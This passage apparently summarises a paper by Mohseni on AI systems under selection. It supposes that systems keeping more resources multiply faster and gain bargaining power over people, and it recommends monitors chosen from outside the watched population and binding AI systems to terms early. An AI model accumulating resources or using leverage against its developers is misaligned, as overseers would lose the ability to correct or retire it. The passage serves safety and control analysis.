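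This calculation assumes that systems that keep more resources will multiply faster. For now, companies decide which systems to copy and which to retire, so they can favour those that serve people well, much as breeders favour tame animals. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. The paper also recommends finding ways to bind AI systems to future terms while people can still stop developing more independent ones, because the systems will have more bargaining power later.
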